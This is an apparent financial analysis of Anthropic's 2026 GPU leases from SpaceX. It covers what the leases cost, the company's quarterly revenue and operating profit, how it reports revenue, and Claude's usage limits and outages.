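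The figure of $5.27 leaves out several things that affect the real cost:

- It applies only to months at the full price. Anthropic paid less in May and June, but it also had fewer GPUs.
- It includes the other processors, storage and networking. Some market rents include these too, but others charge extra for them.
- Anthropic pays whether it uses the GPUs or not. If they were busy for 70 percent of the time, each hour of actual use would cost $7.53.
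- It puts no value on the right to leave after about six months. Customers normally get a lower price for committing to several years, so a short minimum term justifies some of the premium.

The rent would be very profitable for SpaceX if it lasted. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build. If the fee is divided according to the market rents in the table, about $770 million a month comes from Colossus 1, which would repay the building cost in 17 months before running expenses. Electricity is a small part of those expenses. Alderson calculates that 300 MW would cost at most about $160 million a year, less than 2 percent of the site's rent. But the six months of guaranteed rent would cover only between a quarter and just over a third of the building cost, so SpaceX was also taking a risk.

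### What Anthropic got for its money

Anthropic paid the premium because SpaceX's GPUs were already running, and each month of waiting for the capacity it had on order would have cost it sales it could not recover later.

In Amodei's simplified model of an AI company, each dollar of compute used for customers brings in $3. If that ratio applies at market rents, each dollar would bring in a little over $2 at a price 40 percent higher. The $3 is an illustrative figure, not one from Anthropic's accounts, but the price would have to rise much further before Anthropic did better by turning customers away.

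The agreement also left Anthropic exposed to a competitor. If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice in August, Anthropic would lose 325,000 GPUs in early November, far too soon to build or reserve a replacement. It would probably have to bring back tighter usage limits. SpaceX's letter to the regulator suggests that SpaceX would suffer less, because other companies were looking for GPUs, while Anthropic would be competing with many buyers for the few available.

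Musk promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and said SpaceX would give it a "reasonable off-ramp". But he wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk. The terms in the June prospectus contain no such condition, and ActuIA notes that the two companies have not jointly confirmed one. The condition might make little practical difference, since after three months SpaceX could give notice for any reason.

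SpaceX had good reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer, whatever it told the regulator. The full rent of $15 billion a year equaled about 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that by July analysts were pressing SpaceX to justify its valuation, and that renting out computing power had become part of the answer. Ending the agreement without another tenant ready would have been expensive and embarrassing. The greater danger for Anthropic was probably a higher price when the first six months ended, because SpaceX knew the GPUs would be hard to replace.

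Using Colossus 1 also put Anthropic's reputation at risk. Willison described the site's environmental record as particularly bad. Its gas turbines had at first run without US Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls. He also cited credible reports linking the site to more hospital admissions related to poor air quality. Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centers, said he would "simply not run my computing out of this specific data center".

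The right to leave was also useful to Anthropic, which expects cheaper capacity of its own from 2027, including up to 2 GW using AMD chips, and could then stop renting the Memphis GPUs. Until then, a short notice period was worth more to SpaceX than to Anthropic. By the time Anthropic published its S-1 in late October, the two companies had amended and enlarged the agreements so that neither could leave before 2027.

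## How fast did revenue grow, and was the June quarter profitable?

On 20 May 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced the SpaceX agreement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected revenue of at least $10.9 billion in the June quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the March quarter. Anthropic also expected its first operating profit, which Reuters put at $559 million. It expected to spend 56 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute, down from 71 cents in the March quarter. Quartz (2026) noted that Anthropic had shared these figures with investors during a funding round.

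Anthropic announced a week later that the round had raised $65 billion, so it had an obvious reason to show investors a strong quarter. But the revenue forecast was fairly likely to be met, because much of the money had already come in. Quartz cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue for 2026 had reached $10 billion. Subtracting the March quarter leaves a little over $5 billion for April and most of May, which is nearly half the forecast with about 41 days left in the quarter.

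CNBC and Bloomberg confirmed the figures, according to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue* (2026). But Analytics Drift noted in its newsletter that the $559 million profit forecast left out stock-based compensation, the shares a company gives its staff as part of their pay. Giving out shares uses no cash, but accounting rules treat it as an expense, and it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

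### The results Anthropic filed

Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* that by August Anthropic was showing prospective investors preliminary June-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended S-1 lists revenue of $11,555 million and an operating profit of $974 million. The table compares the May forecast with the filed results.

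| Measure | Forecast in May | Filed result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, March quarter | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Revenue, June quarter | At least $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue, March quarter | 71 cents | 71–72 cents |
| Compute per dollar of revenue, June quarter | 56 cents | 48 cents |
| Compute, June quarter | $6.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Operating profit, June quarter | $559 million, before stock-based pay | $974 million, after stock-based pay |

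The forecast of $6.1 billion for compute is 56 percent of $10.9 billion. The March quarter's ratio has to be calculated from the filing. According to Sacra's account of it, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the September quarter. That leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. Subtracting the June quarter's $5.6 billion gives about $3.4 billion for the March quarter, which is 71 or 72 cents per dollar of revenue. This almost exactly matches what the Journal reported in May, so Anthropic probably counted compute the same way in both documents.

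Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter. Williams (2026), who read the whole S-1 for *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, describes this as the company's first operating profit. Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the six months through June, so Anthropic must have lost about $1.67 billion in the March quarter. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

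### Why profit did not beat the forecast by more

Anthropic's revenue was about $0.65 billion above forecast, and its compute spending was about $0.55 billion below. If its other costs had matched the forecast, its operating profit would have been about $1.2 billion above forecast, but it was only about $0.4 billion above.

Most of the missing $0.8 billion comes from comparing two definitions of profit. The $974 million counts stock-based pay as a cost, and the $559 million does not. Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" result, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable contributions that use no cash. Sacra gives an adjusted operating margin of 19 percent for the June quarter, or about $2.2 billion, which is a much better match for the forecast. On that basis, Anthropic beat its forecast by about $1.6 billion:

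Forecast profit $0.56 billion + extra revenue $0.65 billion + lower compute $0.55 billion + lower other costs $0.43 billion ≈ $2.2 billion

Adjusted profit $2.2 billion − stock-based pay and donations $1.2 billion ≈ $0.97 billion

The $0.43 billion figure for lower other costs is the least certain because it is what remains after the other items. The forecast may have counted charitable contributions as a cost, and if so, part of that figure would be another difference in definition, not a saving. The 19 percent margin is also rounded, so the adjusted profit could be about $60 million higher or lower.

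*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half, which implies an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the March quarter. Anthropic therefore moved from a loss in the March quarter to a profit in the June quarter, whether or not stock-based pay is counted as an expense.

### How a company short of compute made a profit

Between the March and June quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent, while its compute spending and its other operating costs each rose by about 64 percent. If Anthropic had still spent 71 or 72 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the March quarter, compute would have cost about $2.7 billion more in the June quarter, and the company would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion.

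The change since late 2025 is even larger. In the December quarter, Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, Tully reports. Revenue for that quarter was about $2 billion by Sacra's figures, so compute must have cost about $3 billion. Over the next three months, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while its compute spending rose by only about an eighth, which is one of the clearest signs of the shortage in its accounts.

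Anthropic calls revenue divided by compute spending its "compute efficiency". The ratio rose from about 1.4 in the March quarter to 2.08 in the June quarter. Better software can raise it, because a model that needs less computation per token can serve more customers on the same GPUs. A shortage can also raise it, because when demand exceeds supply, few GPUs sit idle and the company has a strong incentive to take GPUs away from training. Sacra points out that the compute figure includes spending on more than customers' requests, so postponing a training run would raise the ratio without making the service cheaper to provide.

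In Amodei's simplified model, an AI company that underestimates demand earns more but has less capacity for research. Anthropic's June quarter looks much like this. The company made its first operating profit while it was short of GPUs for much of the quarter, and the published accounts don't show how much of that profit would have remained if it had had enough.

Anthropic spent half a billion dollars less on compute than planned, even though it badly needed more. Late deliveries are one possible reason. If a supplier delivers GPUs in June instead of May, the customer may owe less for the quarter, but it also has fewer GPUs to use until then.

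### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Most of that loss, about $72.4 billion, came from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are worth $1 billion when the loan is made. If the share price doubles, those shares are worth $2 billion. The company then records the note as a $2 billion liability and the extra $1 billion as a loss, even though it has paid nothing. The loss grows if the share price keeps rising.

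Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion at the end of May. Mowshowitz said the loss "was the stock going up forcing revaluing of notes", and he considered the notes already converted for practical purposes. Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, but Anthropic doesn't have to find $72 billion in cash.

The operating loss accounts for another $0.7 billion, which leaves about $7.7 billion of losses from outside Anthropic's operations. Operating profit reflects costs such as salaries, compute and research, but excludes interest and taxes, as Fortune (2026) explains, as well as the costs of some kinds of financing.

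Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the same six months, Tully found. Stock-based pay, which uses no cash, explains part of the difference between that figure and the operating loss. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams.

The charge on the notes covers the whole half-year. Even if only a tenth of it fell in the June quarter, that tenth would have been more than seven times the quarter's operating profit. Anthropic therefore almost certainly had a large net loss in the June quarter, even though it was the company's first with an operating profit. The operating result is the better guide to whether customers were paying enough to cover the cost of running the business.

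### Why the run rate was so much higher than revenue

Anthropic's run rate (its recent sales scaled up to a year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It reached $14 billion in February and $19 billion in March, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It then passed $30 billion in early April and had passed $47 billion by the time Anthropic announced its funding round on 28 May. The table also gives the monthly sales each figure implies and the average monthly growth since the previous row.

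| Date | Run rate | Sales per month | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $0.75 billion | – |
| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | $2.5 billion | 46% |
| 28 May | $47 billion | $3.9 billion | 30% |
| End of July | $65 billion | $5.4 billion | 16% |
| End of October | $80 billion | $6.7 billion | 7% |

The July figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and Sacra estimated the October figure. The growth rates are approximate because Anthropic often announced only that it had passed a round number.

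Revenue for the March quarter was well below a quarter of $30 billion because the run rate started at $9 billion and only approached $30 billion at the end. If the run rate grew at a steady percentage in between, it averaged about $17.4 billion. A quarter of a year at that average comes to:

$17.4 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $4.4 billion

Anthropic's filed revenue for the quarter was $4.73 billion, slightly more than this estimate. The same method gives about $10.7 billion for the June quarter, but Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion. The run rates that seemed so high in the spring were therefore, if anything, a little low. If Anthropic calculated each one from the previous month's sales, it reflected the business as it had been about two weeks earlier, and revenue was growing fast enough for that lag to make a noticeable difference.

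A run rate is a poor forecast when growth is changing quickly. The early April figure would understate revenue over the next twelve months if growth continued and overstate it if customers cut back. It is also only a fair guide if the latest month was typical. Customers who pay by the token can spend heavily on one project and much less after it ends, so their monthly spending is harder to annualize than a subscription.

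### How Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company keeps part of the money. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost (gross reporting), or record only the $80 it receives as revenue (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way.

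Before the S-1 became public, Futurum Group warned that this made Anthropic's revenue hard to compare with that of most public software companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic uses the gross method for these sales.

The choice matters because these marketplaces brought in 48 percent of first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion, by Lorica's reading of the S-1. If the example's illustrative 20 percent share were right, net reporting would cut Anthropic's revenue by almost a tenth. June-quarter revenue would fall from $11.56 billion to about $10.4 billion, and compute costs would rise from 48 percent of revenue to about 53 percent. The operating profit of $974 million would not change.

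Gross reporting can't explain much of the growth between the two quarters, as long as Anthropic used it in both and the marketplaces' share of sales stayed roughly the same. It probably doesn't explain why revenue beat the May forecast either. That forecast put March-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, close to the $4.73 billion Anthropic later filed. If Anthropic had changed methods in between, the two figures would probably differ more.

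How run rate is calculated matters more for comparisons with competitors. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, whose run rate was over $40 billion. Lipschultz and Metz cautioned that the two companies may not calculate the figure the same way. If the share were 20 percent, Anthropic's $65 billion would fall by a tenth to about $59 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI.

### Did SpaceX's reduced fee create the profit?

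Anthropic paid SpaceX less than the full $1.25 billion a month in May and June, while SpaceX was still making the GPUs available. In May, Analytics Drift objected that Anthropic was forecasting its first profit for a quarter that included those two discounted months.

The objection matters because two months at the full fee would have cost $2.5 billion, more than twice the operating profit. But Anthropic did pay something, and SpaceX's accounts show roughly how much.

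SpaceX reported revenue of $7.81 billion for the June quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). One buyer, which SpaceX called only "Customer B", supplied 19.5 percent of it:

$7.81 billion × 0.195 ≈ $1.52 billion

On 29 October Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors considers the report sound but not certain, because neither company's filings confirm it. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic's discount in the June quarter was at most about $0.98 billion ($2.5 billion minus $1.52 billion). That happens to be about equal to its operating profit of $974 million, so paying the full fee for both months would have left Anthropic roughly at break-even.

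That is the worst case, which assumes that Anthropic had all 325,000 GPUs from 1 May, five days before it announced the agreement. Paying half the fee for half the GPUs would not be a discount. The table shows how the result changes with Anthropic's average share of the GPUs over the two months, assuming every GPU cost the same.

| Average share of GPUs available | Cost at the full price | Discount | Operating profit without the discount |
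|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.25 billion | None | $0.97 billion |
| 70% | $1.75 billion | $0.23 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 90% | $2.25 billion | $0.73 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 100% | $2.50 billion | $0.98 billion | About zero |

Neither company has published the delivery dates. If Anthropic got the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in mid-May and the other 105,000 in mid-June, it would have had 59 percent of the total on average, which would have cost about $1.5 billion at the full price. SpaceX recorded almost the same amount, so Anthropic may have received little or no discount per GPU.

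Accounting rules also limit how much an introductory discount can improve a company's early results. A US company with an ordinary operating lease generally spreads the total rent evenly over the term, even if it pays less at first. Anthropic may account for the SpaceX agreements differently, since SpaceX describes them as cloud services.

The objection was stronger in May than it is now. Subtracting the largest possible discount from the forecast profit of $559 million would have left a loss of about $0.4 billion. Anthropic later filed a profit of about $2.2 billion on the comparable measure, before stock-based pay, and the same deduction would still leave about $1.2 billion. Analytics Drift was right to treat the forecast cautiously, but the reduced fee probably explains only a small part of the profit Anthropic reported.

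The SpaceX capacity would cost more in later quarters than it did in the June quarter. A full quarter at the June price costs $3.75 billion, about $2.2 billion more than SpaceX received from Customer B in the June quarter. Anthropic's revenue would have to keep growing quickly to cover the difference, and the company had an operating loss in the September quarter.

### Did the lease cause the growth, or the growth the lease?

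Most of the surge in revenue came before Anthropic had access to the Colossus 1 GPUs. Its run rate had more than tripled, to over $30 billion, by 6 April. Anthropic announced the SpaceX agreement a month later, in the same month as its profit forecast, and expected the GPUs after that. Colossus 1 therefore can't have contributed to revenue in the March quarter or the first five weeks of the June quarter.

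The lease could have started to increase revenue on 6 May, before most of the GPUs were in use, because Anthropic raised its API limits that day and customers who pay by the token could immediately spend more. The higher limits for subscribers would have added revenue mostly by attracting and retaining subscribers.

One way to estimate the effect on the June quarter is to start from what Anthropic spent. It earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in that quarter. It also paid SpaceX about 40 percent more than the market rent, by the estimate made earlier, so a dollar spent there bought less computing. If the $1.52 billion was otherwise as productive as Anthropic's average spending, it brought in:

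$1.52 billion × 2.08 ÷ 1.4 ≈ $2.3 billion

Without that money, revenue would have been about $9.3 billion, still nearly twice the March quarter's total. The contribution could be higher if Anthropic used all the new GPUs for paying customers, since its average includes training. At the $3 per dollar in Amodei's simplified model, instead of $2.08, the contribution would be about $3.3 billion, and revenue without it would still have grown by about three-quarters.

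The timing of sales suggests that the new GPUs had a smaller effect. If Anthropic had earned about $5.3 billion of its June-quarter revenue by 20 May, as the CNBC report implies, it earned about $6.3 billion in the remaining 41 days. At the late-May run rate of $47 billion, 41 days of sales would come to about $5.3 billion with no further growth. That leaves about $1 billion from growth after late May, and the new GPUs account for only part of that if demand was also rising for other reasons. This estimate may be somewhat low because it leaves out any effect between 6 May and late May, and any revenue from customers who would have left if service had not improved.

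The run rate didn't jump after the GPUs arrived. Its average growth fell from 30 percent a month between early April and late May to 16 percent a month between late May and the end of July. This makes it hard to argue that Colossus 1 started the boom. The lease may still have helped, since growth might have slowed even more without the new capacity.

There is much stronger evidence that Anthropic's sales grew first, creating the need for more GPUs and making them affordable. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was selling about $750 million a month, so the full SpaceX fee of $1.25 billion would have exceeded its monthly revenue. By early April, the same fee was half of a month's sales.

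## Did the new capacity end the shortage?

The capacity Anthropic gained after May 2026 eased the shortage but did not end it. By the end of October, some subscribers no longer had a five-hour limit, but weekly caps remained. Anthropic was also renting more and more GPUs at short notice because its cheaper long-term capacity was not ready. The rental costs helped push the company back into an operating loss in the September quarter.

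### Usage limits after June

Anthropic permanently doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on 6 May, but the 50 percent increase in weekly limits a week later was temporary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), the increase applied only to Claude Code, not to the chat apps, and excluded free users.

Anthropic repeatedly extended the offer. In July it gave 19 August as the last day. On 18 August, more than three months after the SpaceX agreement, it extended the offer by only 12 days, to 31 August. Vonk (2026) counts this as the fourth extension in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. Anthropic said it hoped to make the higher limit permanent, but that strong demand might leave capacity tight in the coming weeks.

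Anthropic permanently raised the weekly limits by 25 percent from 14 September, according to Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. If Anthropic measured the increase from the standard limit, a heavy user could now do 25 percent more work in a week than in the spring, but 17 percent less than in August, when the limit was 50 percent above standard.

At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed from Max 20x to Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that prices and weekly allowances stayed the same and that some newer accounts could still face the limit.

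Anthropic's decision to drop the limit for its heaviest subscribers is good evidence that GPUs were less scarce at the busiest hours, because it is unlikely to have done so if they had been as scarce in the mornings as they were in March. Ultra subscribers still had a weekly cap, probably more because of cost than morning demand. People on cheaper plans still had both limits.

### Errors in November and December

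Claude still failed often in the autumn, but the timing and known causes of these failures are less clear evidence of a GPU shortage than they were in March. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists at least six incidents between 10 and 16 November. One affected purchases on the Claude website and another affected the connection to Microsoft 365. More GPUs would not have fixed either problem. The other four involved errors from the models or from several services at once, which could have many causes.

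Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists all the current Claude models as affected on 23 November, along with services including the website, the API and Claude Code. According to the timeline in IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), Anthropic reported finding the cause within 8 minutes and deploying a fix within 18, but IsAIDownNow did not consider service normal until 78 minutes after the start. The errors began at 1:50 a.m. Pacific time, three hours before the period Anthropic had treated as peak in the spring. Anthropic did not publish the cause, but a software fault or a bad configuration fits this pattern better than excess demand.

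On 2 December a billing problem kept some customers from using Claude, just as a shortage would have. They had run out of credit and bought more, but Anthropic said there were delays in applying the purchases. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) timed the incident at 74 minutes.

### Two and a half times as much from SpaceX

Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX grew quickly as the two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October. By June, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. By the time of the October S-1, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December, after which the rent would be about $3.1 billion a month, or 2.48 times the June figure, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

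At the June price of about $5.27 per GPU-hour, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 480,000 more GPUs. Newer chips cost more. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, put SpaceX's price for large groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $10 to $12 an hour in November. At that price, the money would rent only 210,000 to 250,000.

The new terms also bind both companies for longer. Under the June terms, either could have left by early November 2026. Now neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Notice still takes 90 days, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. From December until then, Anthropic will owe between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the rent is split between the two agreements. Anthropic will pay the rest of the $120.5 billion only if both companies want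 to continue.

Anthropic more than doubled its most expensive lease, so it clearly expected to stay short of GPUs for at least another half year. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the September quarter.

Customers may not have needed all of this capacity. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but only about a quarter of that, $2.4 billion, went to serving tokens to customers. Much of the rest must have gone into developing models. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than the total for all compute, so it probably includes other research costs. The division of costs may not exactly match the division of GPUs, but the figures suggest that renting more GPUs also lets Anthropic do training that it could not do while customers had priority.

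### How short-term compute lowered the margin

Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November showed what the extra capacity cost. The table sets the September quarter beside the June quarter.

| Measure | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute | $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
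| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

In the filing, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute "under short-term commitments" and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

The donation charges used no cash and were unrelated to the cost of running Claude. They were three and a half times as large as the loss, so without them Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin, which excludes these charges and stock-based pay, still fell because of the cost of compute. Adjusted profit rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, because revenue was so much higher.

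Anthropic has not said how much more it pays for short-term compute than for capacity under its long contracts. The SpaceX rent in June was about 40 percent above the market rate by the estimate made earlier, and that premium can serve as an illustration:

Same capacity at the lower price: $5.0 billion ÷ 1.4 ≈ $3.6 billion

Compute per dollar of revenue: ($9.86 billion − $1.4 billion) ÷ $16.96 billion ≈ 50 cents

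On this assumption, the high price accounts for about 8 cents of the 10-cent rise in compute cost per dollar of revenue, and without it the adjusted margin would have been about 23 percent. If the premium were 20 percent, the high price would account for about 5 cents. The rest of the rise would have come from having more GPUs per dollar of sales, as expected when a company relaxes its limits and catches up on postponed training.

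Anthropic does not name the supplier of its short-term compute, but SpaceX is the obvious candidate. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX's "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same quarter. If SpaceX supplied all the short-term compute in both quarters, Anthropic's spending on it rose from about $1.5 billion to $5.0 billion, while its other compute spending rose by only about a fifth. SpaceX would then have received about four-fifths of the total increase. Anthropic's long-term orders could not fill the gap in the spring and still had not done so by September.

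Anthropic also earned less revenue per dollar from the additional compute. It spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the June quarter and took in $5.4 billion more in revenue, or about $1.26 for each extra dollar spent, compared with an average of $2.08 in the June quarter. Part of the new capacity went to uses that bring in no immediate sales, such as training and higher limits for subscribers, so the lower figure doesn't mean the purchase was a mistake. But it shows why the operating profit Anthropic earned during the shortage was a poor guide to what it would earn with more GPUs.

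Anthropic's compute costs will rise again once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, with a full quarter's rent about $4.3 billion higher than in the September quarter. Even if its other compute costs stayed the same, Anthropic would need about $7.4 billion more in quarterly revenue, a 43 percent increase, to keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

### Replacing short-term compute

Anthropic plans to replace this capacity as its dedicated sites open under its Anthropic Direct programme. Forlini explains that partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the equipment. She found that the S-1 lists $125.2 billion in rent for the first of these leases, which last five years. Other companies are helping to finance the equipment, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

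If the SpaceX capacity costs 40 percent more than long-term capacity, replacing all of it with long-term capacity would save Anthropic about $0.9 billion a month.

SpaceX can end the agreements before the replacement capacity arrives, although Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic will give up the SpaceX capacity first. According to Anthropic's amended filing, $213.8 billion of its commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by September 2027. For example, a $34.9 billion part of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing.

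Suppliers were also worried about funding. On 25 October, Musk wrote on X that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose revenue depends on AI data centers. He competes with those companies for tenants, so he had reason to exaggerate. If he was even partly right, Anthropic will get some of its cheaper capacity late and will have to keep renting at the higher price.

### What Musk said about taking the GPUs back

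Reports circulated on X on 11 November that Anthropic executives had told stock analysts the company's SpaceX leases would not continue beyond mid-2027. Anthropic did not confirm this, 凤凰网 noted. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. He later claimed Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. He said it could seek another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

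That would be about six times the 1.7 GW SpaceX had running at the end of September, and Musk had an incentive to support the share price. SemiAnalysis, however, told its clients that it expected Anthropic not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 includes 50,000 H200s, so these may be part of the Memphis site that Anthropic urgently needed in May. Both accounts could be true, because a customer can return older chips and rent newer ones.

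Musk has described the rented GPUs as capacity that SpaceX does not yet need for Grok. SpaceX could take them back for its own use after giving notice, but it would lose a large income. Musk told an investment conference on 6 November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year in revenue from $35 billion of investment, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), which gives no breakdown. Anthropic's full rent is $37 billion a year and Google's is $11 billion, so the two contracts would account for nearly all of the $50 billion.

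Musk also told his staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that the income from each chip mattered more than test scores, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that he called wasting GPUs a firing offence. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to take chips from a customer paying $3.1 billion a month and use them to train a model with far fewer users.

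SpaceX may well ask for more money. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on his podcast in November that if new data centers became harder to build, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer Anthropic new ones at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the cancellation clause could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if compute became cheap and plentiful.

### Why growth slowed

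Anthropic's revenue rose 46.7 percent, or $5.4 billion, in the September quarter, after rising 144 percent, or $6.8 billion, in the June quarter. Cape Fear Advisors found no earlier quarter in the published record in which the dollar increase had shrunk. Growth of 144 percent could not have lasted, but Williams considers the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances.

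A shortage of GPUs probably held back Anthropic's growth less than it had in the spring. The company's warning in August suggests that it could not serve everyone that month, but supply grew faster than sales. Compute spending rose 77 percent, and even after removing a 40 percent premium from the short-term part of that spending, capacity would have grown by over 60 percent. Anthropic also gave up about $600 million of revenue through price cuts and discounts, and a company that has to turn away paying customers has little reason to charge them less.

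Anthropic's price cuts fit well with the explanation that its rivals had grown stronger, and Nolan links them to price cuts by competitors. Mowshowitz adds that users disliked several versions of Opus released in 2026 but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra model. Some customers were also unhappy about how long Anthropic kept their data when they used its Fable model. Some of this evidence is enthusiasts' opinion, but it matters because coders can change models in minutes and Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on its newest releases.

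There is little evidence that the slowdown was seasonal, with businesses that pay by the token spending less while people take holidays between July and September. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew by 76 percent in the September quarter, to $1.38 billion, and by only about 45 percent in the December quarter, when growth should have recovered from any summer lull. Growth did not obviously recover in October 2026 either. Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of that month implies growth of about 7 percent a month since the middle of the September quarter, compared with almost 14 percent a month over the three months before that.

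Williams raises the possibility that Claude Code and Anthropic's other products have already reached most of the people who will pay for them. Anthropic's customer figures seem to contradict this. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had brought in over $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

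However, that last figure is slow to reflect a change in growth. If a customer's monthly bill rose from $10,000 in September 2025 to $90,000 in June 2026 and then stayed there, the figure for September 2026 would still be a ninefold increase. The customer figures show that demand grew enormously over the year, but not whether it was still growing quickly at the end.

Stronger rivals and lower prices therefore best explain the September quarter, though the August shortage also contributed. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the December quarter. If growth doesn't improve with Anthropic's newer models and extra GPUs, the case for saturation will be much stronger.

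### Long commitments and customers who can leave

In the spring Anthropic had too few GPUs because it had ordered cautiously. By November it had committed to so much capacity that having too much was the more serious danger. Published totals for these commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things.

| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud capacity, including $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft |
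| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud capacity plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total for compute in the October S-1 |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended S-1, including those signed after 30 September |

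Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) found another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside this total, which would bring it to more than $1 trillion. These payments look like a later version of the $125 billion to $150 billion in Forlini's total. If so, her figure includes payments that the $895.4 billion leaves out.

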